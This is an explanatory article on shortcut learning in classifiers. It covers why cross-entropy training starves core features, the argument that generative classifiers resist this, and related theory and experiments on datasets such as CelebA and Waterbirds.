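# Why modeling every input feature might resist gradient starvation and shortcut learning

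## The argument and the terms it uses

Shortcut learning is a common failure of machine-learning classifiers, the programs that assign a label to an input such as a photograph or a comment. A classifier learns from labeled examples. If some easily detected property happens to occur with the label in most of them, the classifier may come to rely on that property and then fail on inputs where the two don't occur together. One proposed remedy is a generative classifier, which learns to predict the input from the label, whereas most classifiers learn to predict the label from the input. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) gives the fullest argument for this approach, which is that a model of the whole input cannot leave out the parts that matter.

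### An example: hair color

A standard test case uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task is to tell whether the person has blond hair. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the faces by hair color and gender to study shortcuts, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the number of training photographs of each kind:

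| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |

Only 2% of the men are blond, compared with 24% of the women. Hair is the core feature, meaning a part of the input whose relation to the label holds both in training and in new settings. Gender is the shortcut (many papers say "spurious feature"), an easily learned part of the input that agrees with the label in most training examples but not reliably elsewhere. A network that has learned to label every man "not blond" is right about 98% of the men in the training data and wrong about all the blond ones.

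*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes shortcuts from core features by their availability, meaning how easily a network can extract them, and by how well they predict the label. A shortcut is more available but less predictive than the core feature. The argument depends on both differences. If hair were as easy to extract as gender, a network would have no particular tendency to rely on gender, and if gender predicted the label better than hair did, even an ideal learner would rely on it.

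Each combination of label and shortcut forms a group. In the majority groups the shortcut agrees with the label, and in the minority groups it disagrees. Blond men are the minority group that matters in CelebA, though the dataset fits this division a bit loosely, because most of the women are not blond either and so being a woman is a poor predictor of hair color. Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by combining bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, fits it better. Of its 4,795 training pictures, 4,555 show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, and 240 show a mismatch.

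Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. It can be much lower than average accuracy. The standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA classified 94.8% of test photographs correctly on average, but only 41.1% in its worst group. The same network classified 99.9% of the *training* photographs correctly even in its worst group, so it had fitted the rare cases without learning anything from them that carried over reliably to new faces.

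### Two kinds of classifier

A discriminative classifier outputs $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label $y$ given the input $x$. Its usual training loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p(y \mid x)$ for the correct label, which falls to zero as that probability approaches one.

A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the input given each label. Training minimizes the likelihood loss, $-\log p(x \mid y)$, and since $x$ is the whole photograph, this loss depends on the hair, the jaw, the collar and the wall behind. To classify, the model applies Bayes' rule:

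$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the prior, the share of examples with label $y$. The denominator is the same for every label, so the classifier picks the label with the largest numerator. It must score the input once per label, and *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) points out that the computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of labels.

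In CelebA, the odds against a person being blond are 5.7 to 1 before the photograph is considered. Men make up 48% of the people who are not blond and under 6% of those who are, a ratio of about 8.4, so by Bayes' rule the odds against blond for a man are 48 to 1. If hair of a given color looks the same on men and women, a generative classifier will label a man blond only when the hair in his photograph is more than 48 times as probable under "blond" as under "not blond". A generative classifier therefore uses the gender shortcut too, but it weighs gender against the hair, and the outcome depends on how well the model has learned the hair.

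Both kinds of model are usually neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training typically works by gradient descent. The gradient lists how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and at each step the training program moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The network's features are the result of many thousands of these steps. If recognizing hair better would barely lower the loss, the gradient towards that improvement is close to zero, and the network stays bad at recognizing hair, even if the skill might be useful on later photographs.

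With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the two losses lead to the same classifier, because applying Bayes' rule to the true $p(x \mid y)$ and the true prior gives the true $p(y \mid x)$. The argument for the generative classifier therefore has to be about what training reaches with a limited number of examples and an imperfect model.

### How current models score a label

Generative classifiers date back at least to the 1930s, with linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions). They long lacked good models of $p(x \mid y)$ for photographs and text, but two families of generative model now provide them.

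A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into an image,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the noise level $t$ rises, and the network predicts $\epsilon$ from the noisy image and the label. Nobody can compute $p(x \mid y)$ exactly for such a model. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) uses the average prediction error in its place:

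$$\log p(x \mid y) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon \rVert^2\big] + \text{constant}$$

According to *DiffImaginE* (2026), with a suitable weighting of the noise levels, the error corresponds to the negative of a lower bound on $\log p(x \mid y)$, up to a constant that all labels share. The label with the lowest error is therefore chosen. (The formula in Li, Kumar and Pathak lacks the minus sign, but in their text they also pick the label with the lowest error.) For a CelebA photograph, their procedure draws 100 samples of noise, runs the network on each one with the label "blond" and again with "not blond", and compares the two average errors. The intuition is that noise hides part of the hair, and the correct label helps the network work out what lies underneath.

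An autoregressive model, the type behind most chatbots, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each from those before it. Li and colleagues put a special token for the label at the start of the sequence, so that the log-likelihood of the text is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, y)$$

The generative classifier reads the text once per candidate label and picks the label with the highest total log-probability. Its loss for each token is a cross-entropy, as is the discriminative classifier's loss, but the discriminative classifier predicts only the label, while the generative one predicts every token of the text. If the label is placed after the text instead of before it, the same network learns $p(x)$ and then $p(y \mid x)$, and can classify in one pass by predicting the last token. *Generative vs Discriminative*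 (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement "pseudo-generative" and distinguishes it from a fully generative classifier.

### The argument in four claims

Li and colleagues give the core of their argument in a single paragraph. Spelled out, it is a chain of four claims.

1. Once the shortcut fits most of the training examples, the cross-entropy gradient from those examples shrinks towards zero, and the network learns the core feature slowly or not at all.
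2. The likelihood loss has no such stopping point. It keeps producing a gradient for every feature of the input that the model still predicts badly.
3. By following that gradient, the model learns how the core feature depends on the label.
4. Bayes' rule then gives the greater weight to whichever feature goes with the label more consistently, and that is the core feature.

A discriminative network that has learned to recognize men may give a photograph of a dark-haired man a 0.99 probability of "not blond" based on the face alone. The loss on that photograph is then almost zero, and so is its gradient. The network could learn what "not blond" looks like from the dark hair, but the hair hardly changes the parameters. This weakening of one feature's training signal by another is called gradient starvation. CelebA has 66,874 photographs of dark-haired men. The remaining gradient comes mostly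 from the minority examples. According to Li and colleagues, the network overfits those examples.

A generative model still has much to learn from the same photograph. Knowing that the face belongs to a man does not determine the color of the pixels above the forehead, and the likelihood loss stays high until the model predicts those pixels well. This is what Li and colleagues mean when they write that generative classifiers "cannot stop at just the spurious features".

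The third claim is a further step, because a model can learn to predict hair well from the eyebrows or the neighboring strands without using the label. It would then assign a high likelihood to every photograph under both labels. The hair would barely affect the comparison between "blond" and "not blond", so gender would decide it. Lewis and Fan (2019) encountered this problem in *Generative Question Answering*, with a system that scores how probable a question is given each possible answer. They warned that such a model can "overfit as a language model on questions, and ignore dependencies to the ...". The likelihood loss does reward using the label wherever the label improves the prediction, but that reward may be small compared with the reward for using everything else in the input.

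The last claim is arithmetic, which Waterbirds can illustrate. The log-odds are the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the two labels. When features are independent given the label, each one adds separately to the log-odds. In Waterbirds the background agrees with the bird 95% of the time, so a water background favors "waterbird" by 19 to 1, which adds 2.9. If the model has also learned a cue from the bird itself that agrees with the label 99% of the time, that cue favors its label by 99 to 1, or 4.6. When the bird and background conflict, the prediction then follows the bird (ignoring that landbirds are more common). If the cue agrees with the label only 90% of the time, it favors its label by 9 to 1, or 2.2, and the prediction follows the background.

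The argument therefore depends on the core feature being more consistent than the shortcut feature. Li and colleagues take this to be true more or less by definition, since we expect a core feature to predict the label most reliably. But Bayes' rule uses the consistency of the feature *as the model has learned it*. If the model has learned to detect water precisely but a duck's bill only roughly, the bill may well be the less consistent feature.

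### Where the argument came from

The complaint against cross-entropy goes back to *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018). They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool a network. In the familiar kind, a change too small for people to notice changes the network's answer. Jacobsen and colleagues looked for the reverse, changes that turn the picture into something else without changing the network's answer.

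The researchers built an invertible network, which loses no information, so the original image can be recovered exactly from the network's final values. The classifier uses only a few of those values, one per class. They combined the class values from one image with the remaining values from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second image, yet the network gave them exactly the same class probabilities as the first. Most of what a person would use to recognize the object was in the values the classifier did not use.

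They attributed much of the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which they wrote gives "no incentive to explain all class-dependent aspects of the input". They modified the loss rather than replacing it. A second classifier tries to predict the label from the unused values, the main network is trained to make that impossible, and a likelihood term on the unused values stabilizes training. They tested this on handwritten digits to which they had added a single pixel whose position revealed the class, and removed the pixel at test time. With the same architecture, the error was 57% under plain cross-entropy and 35% under the modified loss. The network still classified by $p(y \mid x)$, without using Bayes' rule.

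Lewis and Fan's paper at the same conference, ICLR 2019, already contained that part and comes much closer to the present argument. They argued that discriminative losses "saturate" once a simple correlation makes the answer likely. For example, a model asked the color of the grass in a picture can answer "green" without looking. But a model that has to generate the question from the answer and the picture needs to connect the picture with the word "grass". Their system learned a prior over answers and a likelihood for questions, and chose the answer with the highest product of the two.

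Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) repeated the diagnosis in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a general review of shortcuts. They wrote that cross-entropy "encourages DNNs [deep neural networks] to stop learning once a simple predictor is found", and credited the point to the 2018 paper. They were more cautious about generative modeling as a cure. They agreed that learning to generate the data forces a network to model every variation in it, but said this alone need not yield representations that are useful for other tasks, let alone ones that hold up in new settings. In *Chroma-VAE*, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) called the hope that generative modeling prevents shortcut learning a "prior belief" and argued against it, although they worked with hybrids that combine $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$, not with models of $p(x \mid y)$.

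Li and colleagues presented their version of the argument at a workshop in 2024 and at ICLR in 2025. They cite the 2020 review but neither of the two earlier papers. They added much stronger generative models and the hypothesis about consistency, which is that a generative classifier learns the core feature and also tends to rely on it more than on the shortcut. Kasa and colleagues dispute this for text, and think the need to model everything in the input may itself be the weakness.

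## How cross-entropy training slows the learning of weaker features

The first of the four claims is that the cross-entropy gradient shrinks once the shortcut fits most of the training examples. A single derivative shows this in a linear model.

### The factor that all features share

Take two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and a model that multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adds up the results to get a score, $f(x)=\sum_j w_j x_j$. The margin is $m = y f(x)$, which is positive when the score has the right sign. The model gives the correct label the probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so the cross-entropy loss (or logistic loss, as many papers call it when there are two labels) is

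$$\ell = \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right).$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to the margin is $-1/(1+e^{m})$, and the derivative of the margin with respect to $w_j$ is $y x_j$. One step of gradient descent on this example, with step size $\eta$, therefore changes the weight by

$$\Delta w_j = \eta \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} \cdot y\,x_j .$$

The last part, $y x_j$, differs between features and is large where the feature is strong. The fraction in the middle is the same for every feature and equals the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. It therefore depends on how well the model already classifies the example, regardless of which feature it relies on.

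| Margin | Shared factor | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.047 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.009% |

Once the shortcut alone gives an example a margin of 5, that example contributes only about 1.3% as much gradient to the core feature as it did at the start of training.

Suppose that every example shows the shortcut with strength 3 and the core feature with strength 1, and that both always agree with the label. Starting from zero, each step raises the shortcut's weight three times as much as the core feature's weight, and its contribution to the margin (weight times strength) nine times as much. When the margin reaches 5, the shortcut contributes 4.5 of it and the core feature 0.5. Given an input that shows only the core feature, this model would assign the correct label a probability of 0.62. Had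 the shortcut been missing from the data, the same amount of training would have brought the core feature's margin to 2.6, for a probability of 0.93. (With very small steps, the margin after training time $t$ satisfies $m + e^m - 1 = \lVert x\rVert^2 t$, where $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is 10 with the shortcut and 1 without it.)

The signal never reaches zero, so the core feature keeps growing. But its contribution doubles from 0.5 to 1 only when the total margin reaches 10, which by the same formula takes about 145 times as much training as reaching 5.

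Deep networks have the same factor. If $\theta_j$ is any parameter of a network with score $f$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_j} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\; y\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) gives a bound of this kind for networks that combine two types of input, such as text and images. The gradient reaching the part of the network that processes the weaker input is at most a constant times the error of the joint prediction, and that error shrinks as the network learns to predict the label from the stronger input.

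The two cases differ in the last term, which is fixed at $x_j$ in a linear model but changes during training in a network. This term is typically small for a feature that the network has barely begun to compute, so the network learns a complex core feature slowly at first, even before the shared factor has dropped.

### Frequent features and rare ones

The term "gradient starvation" comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They studied how a feature's frequency affects learning. In their setup, two features appear only in examples of class 1, so the presence of either identifies the class. The first appears in every example of the class, and the second in only a fraction $r$ of them. The network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones.

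Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stand for how strongly the hidden layer responds to the frequent and the rare feature, and $z$ for the weight on its output. Training then changes the two responses at the rates

$$\alpha' = \frac{r z}{1+e^{z(\alpha+\beta)}} + \frac{(1-r)\,z}{1+e^{z\alpha}}, \qquad \beta' = \frac{r z}{1+e^{z(\alpha+\beta)}} .$$

The rare feature has only one term, with $\alpha$ in its denominator. Every example that contains the rare feature also contains the frequent one, so the better the network has learned the frequent feature, the more slowly it learns the rare one.

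Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a limit on how confidently the network can classify an input from the rare feature alone. If training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 99.99%, or log-odds of 9.2, then the log-odds for an input that shows only the rare feature are at most $9.2r$, where $r$ is the fraction of the class's examples that contain the feature. If the feature occurs in a tenth of the examples, the limit is 0.92, or a probability of 72%. If it occurs in one example in a hundred, the limit is a probability of 52%, even though the feature never appeared with the other class.

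Rarity and competition both slow the learning of the weaker feature. A feature that occurs in a tenth of the examples gets a tenth of the updates, with or without a competitor. Without a competitor, the examples containing it would keep a factor near one half until the network learned it, so it would eventually catch up. The shared denominator prevents this because learning the competitor shrinks the factor on those examples first.

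The proof needs strong assumptions, as the researchers acknowledge. For instance, it assumes that no hidden unit responds to both classes at the start of training. To test the idea without those assumptions, they brightened pictures of dogs, darkened pictures of cats, and trained a standard deep network to tell them apart. It classified altered test pictures perfectly and unaltered ones with 43.2% accuracy. Starvation would produce this result, but they didn't measure the gradients. Brightness was also by far the simplest feature in the pictures, so the network may have relied on it for other reasons as well.

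### Strong features and weak ones

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, replaced frequency with a more general notion of strength. They analyzed very wide networks, whose parameters barely move during training. The outputs of such a network are close to a linear function of its parameters, $\hat y = \Phi\theta$, where the matrix $\Phi$ has a row for each training example and a column for each parameter. (Papers call this the neural tangent kernel regime.)

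They multiplied each row of $\Phi$ by the example's label and applied a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions:

$$Y\Phi = U S V^{\top}.$$

Row $j$ of $V^\top$ is a feature, meaning a mathematical direction that need not correspond to anything a person would name, such as hair. The singular value $s_j$ is the feature's strength, and column $j$ of $U$ lists how much of the feature each example contains. The network's response to the feature, $z_j$, is the sum of all the examples' margins, each weighted by the example's entry in that column.

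Pezeshki and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Without it, the margins on separable data would grow forever and there would be no endpoint to analyze. If $z_j^*$ is the response to feature $j$ when training has converged, then feature $i$ starves feature $j$ when

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0 .$$

In words, making feature $i$ stronger would leave the finished network less responsive to feature $j$.

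To find out when this happens, they rewrote the training problem with one variable per example, $\alpha_i$. At the solution it equals $1/(1+e^{m_i})$, the shared factor from the linear model. The responses are then

$$z^* = \frac{1}{c}\, S^2 U^{\top} \alpha^*,$$

where $c$ is the weight of the penalty. A strong feature raises the margins of the examples that contain it and so lowers their $\alpha_i$. Any other feature in those examples has to build its response from these smaller values.

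Their theorem covers two features and two examples. Each example contains mostly one feature, with weight $\sqrt{1-\delta^2}$, and a little of the other, with weight $-\delta$ in the first example and $\delta$ in the second. The small number $\delta$ measures how much the features overlap. At $\delta=0$, each feature appears only in its own example, or block of examples, and neither affects the other. With a small overlap and $s_1^2 > s_2^2$, the derivative of $z_2^*$ with respect to $s_1^2$ is negative, so the stronger feature starves the weaker one.

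The theorem gives only the sign of the effect, not its size. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated the effect with two data points and a larger overlap ($\delta = 0.6$), keeping the second strength at 2 and raising the first from 2 to 6. In the solution for $c=1$, the response to the first feature rises from about 1.5 to 3.6, while the response to the second falls from 0.21 to 0.16. This drop is fairly mild, but it meets their definition of starvation.

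The assumption about $U$ also fits typical shortcut data poorly, because nearly every example in such data contains both the shortcut and the core feature. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, checked the assumption for a simple linear task with a shortcut and found that it didn't hold. The definition also concerns the end of training, whereas the intuition is about what happens during training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that Pezeshki and colleagues did not explicitly show gradients diminishing as training proceeds.

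In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two classes of points that form interlocking crescents in a plane. In one version, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In the other version, the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line just fit between the classes. The network then separated them by the horizontal coordinate alone, with a boundary that ran very close to the points. The vertical coordinate was about as informative as before, but the loss could get near zero without it. Longer training did not produce a curved boundary, and neither did weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training), batch normalization (rescaling the values inside the network) or a different optimizer.

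### What the minority examples change

So far the strong feature has predicted every label correctly. A real shortcut fails on the minority examples, so their loss stays large. If the shortcut gives majority examples a margin of $\gamma$, it gives minority examples a margin of $-\gamma$. At $\gamma=5$ the shared factor is 0.0067 for the majority and 0.9933 for the minority, so each minority example contributes a gradient 148 times as large as each majority example does.

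In the simplest case, a shortcut and a core feature are equally strong, but the core feature always agrees with the label while the shortcut disagrees in a share $q$ of the examples. At the start of training, every example has a factor of one half. The minority examples pull the shortcut's weight the wrong way, so its signal is $\tfrac12(1-2q)$, compared with $\tfrac12$ for the core feature. With a minority of 5%, the shortcut gets 90% of the core feature's signal. For the network to learn the shortcut faster, the shortcut must be somewhat stronger than the core feature or easier to compute. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a condition of this form for linearized networks, which learn the shortcut faster early in training if its strength, multiplied by a number that reflects how often it agrees with the label, exceeds the strength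 of the core feature.

Now suppose the shortcut has taken the lead and the network uses nothing else. The shortcut's weight stops growing when the pulls from the two groups cancel:

$$\frac{1-q}{1+e^{\gamma}} = \frac{q}{1+e^{-\gamma}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \gamma^* = \log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

In Waterbirds, 5% of the training pictures are mismatched ($q = 0.05$), so $\gamma^*$ is 2.9, the same log-odds that Bayes' rule gives for the background. The matched and mismatched pictures both push the core feature's weight in the right direction, and their signals add up to $2q(1-q) = 0.095$, which is 19% of the starting value. The 240 mismatched pictures supply half of this. If only 1% of the pictures were mismatched, the signal would fall to 4% of its starting value, and at 0.1% it would fall to 0.4%.

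In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved results about a nonlinear network without linearizing it. Each input is a list of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the first two values, so the label depends on whether they differ. The third value is a shortcut that usually equals the label. The core feature is harder to learn than the shortcut because neither of the first two values alone carries information about the label. Training uses fresh examples at every step.

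In this analysis, training has two phases. In the first, the shared factor is close to one half and starvation plays no part. Both features grow exponentially at similar rates, but the shortcut has a large head start because its initial push is about $\sqrt d$ times as large. In the second phase, the shortcut has produced large margins on the majority examples, and its growth slows. The growth of the core feature is now limited by a term proportional to $e^{-\gamma}$, which is starvation in the original sense. Once the network has trained on as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without a shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority examples as $d$ grows.

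The proof requires the minority share to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. If the share stays constant, the shortcut's margin overshoots $\gamma^*$ and comes back down, which leaves some signal for the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyzed this case only for an idealized single neuron. There, the shortcut's margin settles at $\gamma^*$, and the core feature grows exponentially at a rate of $2q(1-q)\gamma^*$ until it overtakes the shortcut. By their formula, if the core feature starts at a size of 0.01, cutting the minority share from 5% to 0.1% makes overtaking the shortcut take about 22 times as long. In simulations of whole networks with large enough minority shares, some neurons switched to the core feature partway through training while others kept the shortcut, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

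The 2026 theory supports the mechanism but revises the explanation in two ways. The shortcut gets its early lead because it is easier to learn, and starvation then prolongs that lead. As long as new minority examples keep arriving, starvation seems only to delay the network's learning of weaker features.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on unlimited data in which the core feature and the shortcut were both logical functions of the input. They varied how complex the shortcut was and how often it agreed with the core feature. Simpler and more reliable shortcuts slowed the learning of the core feature. The delay stayed small up to some level of agreement, then rose steeply. Even when the shortcut agreed in 99% of examples, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, while retaining the shortcut in a separate group of neurons.

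A real dataset has a fixed set of examples, so a network sees the same 240 mismatched pictures repeatedly. It can reduce their loss by memorizing them, and then their training signal disappears too. In Puli and colleagues' linear task, the model fitted the minority examples using random noise in the inputs. Qiu and colleagues found that on datasets of limited size, slower learning of the core feature went along with worse final performance.

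With no minority examples, nothing stops the shortcut's margin from growing. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, created such a case with collages of four small images, each from a different standard dataset. In the training data, each of the four images predicted the correct label. The network could learn from any one of them when the other three were random. When all four were informative, it used only the handwritten digit, the easiest of the four, and never did better than chance on test sets where only one of the other images was informative. This happened in every run, with 32 networks per experiment and five repetitions, and popular regularizers made no difference.

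### Spectral decoupling as a test of the mechanism

If large margins on the majority examples are what starves the core feature, then keeping margins small should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with a method they call spectral decoupling. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs:

$$\ell = \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right) + \frac{c}{2} f(x)^2 .$$

The reasoning behind the penalty is that a network can lower the loss on an example either by becoming more confident in a feature it has already learned or by learning a new one. Becoming more confident in a learned feature also raises confidence on all the other examples with that feature, which increases the penalty. In the equations for the $\alpha_i$, the penalty cancels the matrices $U$ and $S$, so each $\alpha_i$ evolves independently and all of them settle at the same value. All training examples then have the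 same margin. A network that relies on the shortcut alone can't have equal margins, since its margins have opposite signs in the two groups.

However, a shared factor still multiplies every feature's update. With the penalty, this factor is $1/(1+e^m) - cm$, which reaches zero at a finite margin (3.4 for $c=0.01$). On a single majority example, the core feature's signal therefore runs out sooner than under plain cross-entropy. In the two-feature model with a minority share $q$, the core feature's signal when the shortcut stops growing is still $2q(1-q)$, whatever the value of $c$. The penalty does reduce the margin at which the shortcut stops growing, from 2.9 to 1.4 for $q=5\%$ and $c=0.1$, so a core feature that the network learns later has less to outweigh.

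The main experiment used Colored MNIST, a set of red or green handwritten digits, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Color matches the label in 80% to 90% of training examples, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of test examples. A network trained with plain cross-entropy scored 23.7% on the test set, and one trained with spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. A network given the digits in gray scored 73.0%.

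To see what the networks had learned, Pezeshki and colleagues tested them on blank images that had a color but no digit. Both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned color and relied on it, which gave wrong answers. The entropy of the predictions, which measures uncertainty, was 0.00 for the plain network and 0.41 for the penalized network. When the images also showed digits, the plain network scored 23.9% and the penalized network 67.2%. The penalized network had learned shape as well as color, and it was unsure enough about color for shape to outweigh it. This fits the two-feature model, where the penalty limits the shortcut's influence.

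Colored MNIST is an odd test of starvation, though, because a quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong. Shape therefore agrees with the label only 75% of the time, less often than color does in the training data. By Bayes' rule, a classifier that had learned both features perfectly from the training data would follow color whenever the two conflicted, and would do very badly on the test set. To reach 68.4%, spectral decoupling must have not only let the network learn the weaker feature but also made it rely on color less than the training data warrant.

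Tuning probably contributed a lot to that. The researchers chose the settings using the test data, as was usual for this benchmark, and their search led them to apply the penalty only from step 450 of training onward. They wrote that the results should be read only as a "probe" showing that the method can give some control over which features a network learns.

They also applied the method to hair color in CelebA. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. A method that requires the gender of each person in the training data reached 87.78% on the worst group. This experiment used a different version of the penalty, which pulls the outputs towards a target value instead of zero. Each class has its own target and weight, and the researchers chose the four settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy. They said they treated the classes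 separately partly because dark hair is much more common than blond hair. Correcting for that imbalance would by itself make the network label more people blond, including blond men, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from relieving starvation.

In an independent test, however, the simple penalty brought no improvement. Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, cut small squares out of images of prostate tissue. In training, 25% of the benign samples and 2.5% of the cancerous ones had these cutouts, and in the test set all of the cancerous samples and none of the benign ones did. The version of the penalty with four settings raised accuracy from 75.2% to 83.7%. Networks trained on images that all had cutouts reached 87.5%. But the researchers had tuned the four settings on the test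 set, and small changes to them reduced accuracy significantly. They had more success with images from other hospitals, where a simpler search for the settings gained up to 9.5 percentage points.

Spectral decoupling's successes also have a competing explanation. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, which falls outside the starvation theorem, plain cross-entropy did worse than chance on the test data, while spectral decoupling reached 100%. They attribute the success to the penalty's tendency to even out the margins, and the failure to cross-entropy's bias toward the classifier with the largest minimum margin. That bias concerns the final solution, while starvation concerns how fast the model learns each feature. Both accounts can explain an improvement from spectral decoupling, so these experiments are only weak evidence for starvation in particular.

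### When starvation helps

Starvation does harm only if the dominant feature is the wrong one. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggested that it might partly explain why neural networks generalize as well as they do, since once a network has fitted its examples with a few common features, little gradient remains for learning the quirks of individual ones. Pezeshki and colleagues made the same conjecture for training and test data that come from the same source. If hair color were the easiest feature in CelebA, starvation would keep a network from learning that blond people in the training photographs happen to wear certain collars or stand in front of certain walls.

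## Why the finished cross-entropy classifier still relies on the shortcut

Starvation on its own only delays learning of the core feature. But researchers have worked out where training ends for linear models, and the finished classifier can still depend mainly on the shortcut. This can happen even when the core feature predicts every label correctly and the shortcut does not.

### Where gradient descent ends up

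A dataset is linearly separable if some set of weights gives every example a positive margin, and usually many different sets do. Multiplying any of these sets by a large enough number multiplies every margin too, which brings the cross-entropy loss as close to zero as one likes. The loss therefore doesn't determine which of these classifiers training will find.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent leads to one in particular. Whatever the starting point, and as long as the steps are small enough, the weights turn towards the direction of

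$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every example } i .$$

This is the max-margin classifier, or hard-margin support vector machine. Of all the classifiers that give every example a margin of at least 1, it has the smallest squared norm (the sum of the squared weights). Equivalently, among classifiers with the same norm, it has the largest minimum margin.

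The finished classifier still relies on the shortcut because of the shared factor $1/(1+e^m)$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ when the margin $m$ is large. An example with a margin of 10 therefore contributes about 22,000 times as much gradient as one with a margin of 20. Late in training, nearly all the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins, and the final direction of the weights is a weighted sum of those examples alone.

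The weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The gap between the current direction and the max-margin direction therefore shrinks only as $1/\log t$, so halving it takes roughly the square of the number of steps. The loss falls much faster, as $1/t$.

This slow drift is often useful. Soudry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 100 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the training error fell from 1.2% to zero and the error on held-out photographs from 10.4% to 8.9%.

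The theorem is about linear models, but according to *Position* (2026), later work extended it to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. The result also depends on the loss and the optimizer. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) found in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that losses that fall off too slowly at large margins don't lead to the max-margin classifier. In linear models, Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales the steps for each parameter, converges to a different classifier, one that keeps the largest single weight small instead of the sum of squared weights. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rich and the Simple* that on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, networks trained with Adam had better worst-group accuracy than those trained with ordinary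 stochastic gradient descent.

### A task with a perfect core feature

To find out what the max-margin bias does to shortcuts, Puli and colleagues devised a task that a linear model could solve with the core feature alone. Each input has three parts:

$$x = [\,B z,\; y,\; \epsilon\,].$$

The first entry is the shortcut, where $z$ equals the label $y$ in 90% of the training examples and $-y$ in the rest. The second is the core feature, which always equals $y$. The factor $B$ makes the shortcut larger than the core feature. The remaining entries, $\epsilon$, are random noise unrelated to the label.

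A linear model trained on 1,000 examples with $B=10$ and 300 dimensions in total classified all of the training examples correctly. On test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, even after 50,000 epochs. The training loss was around $10^{-9}$, so the model was not stuck at a poor solution to the training objective.

The classifier was about 90% accurate on test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% accurate where it disagreed. A model that relied more on the core feature than on the shortcut would have scored at least 50% in both groups. The classifier had used the shortcut for the majority examples and the noise for the minority examples, which worked only on the training set.

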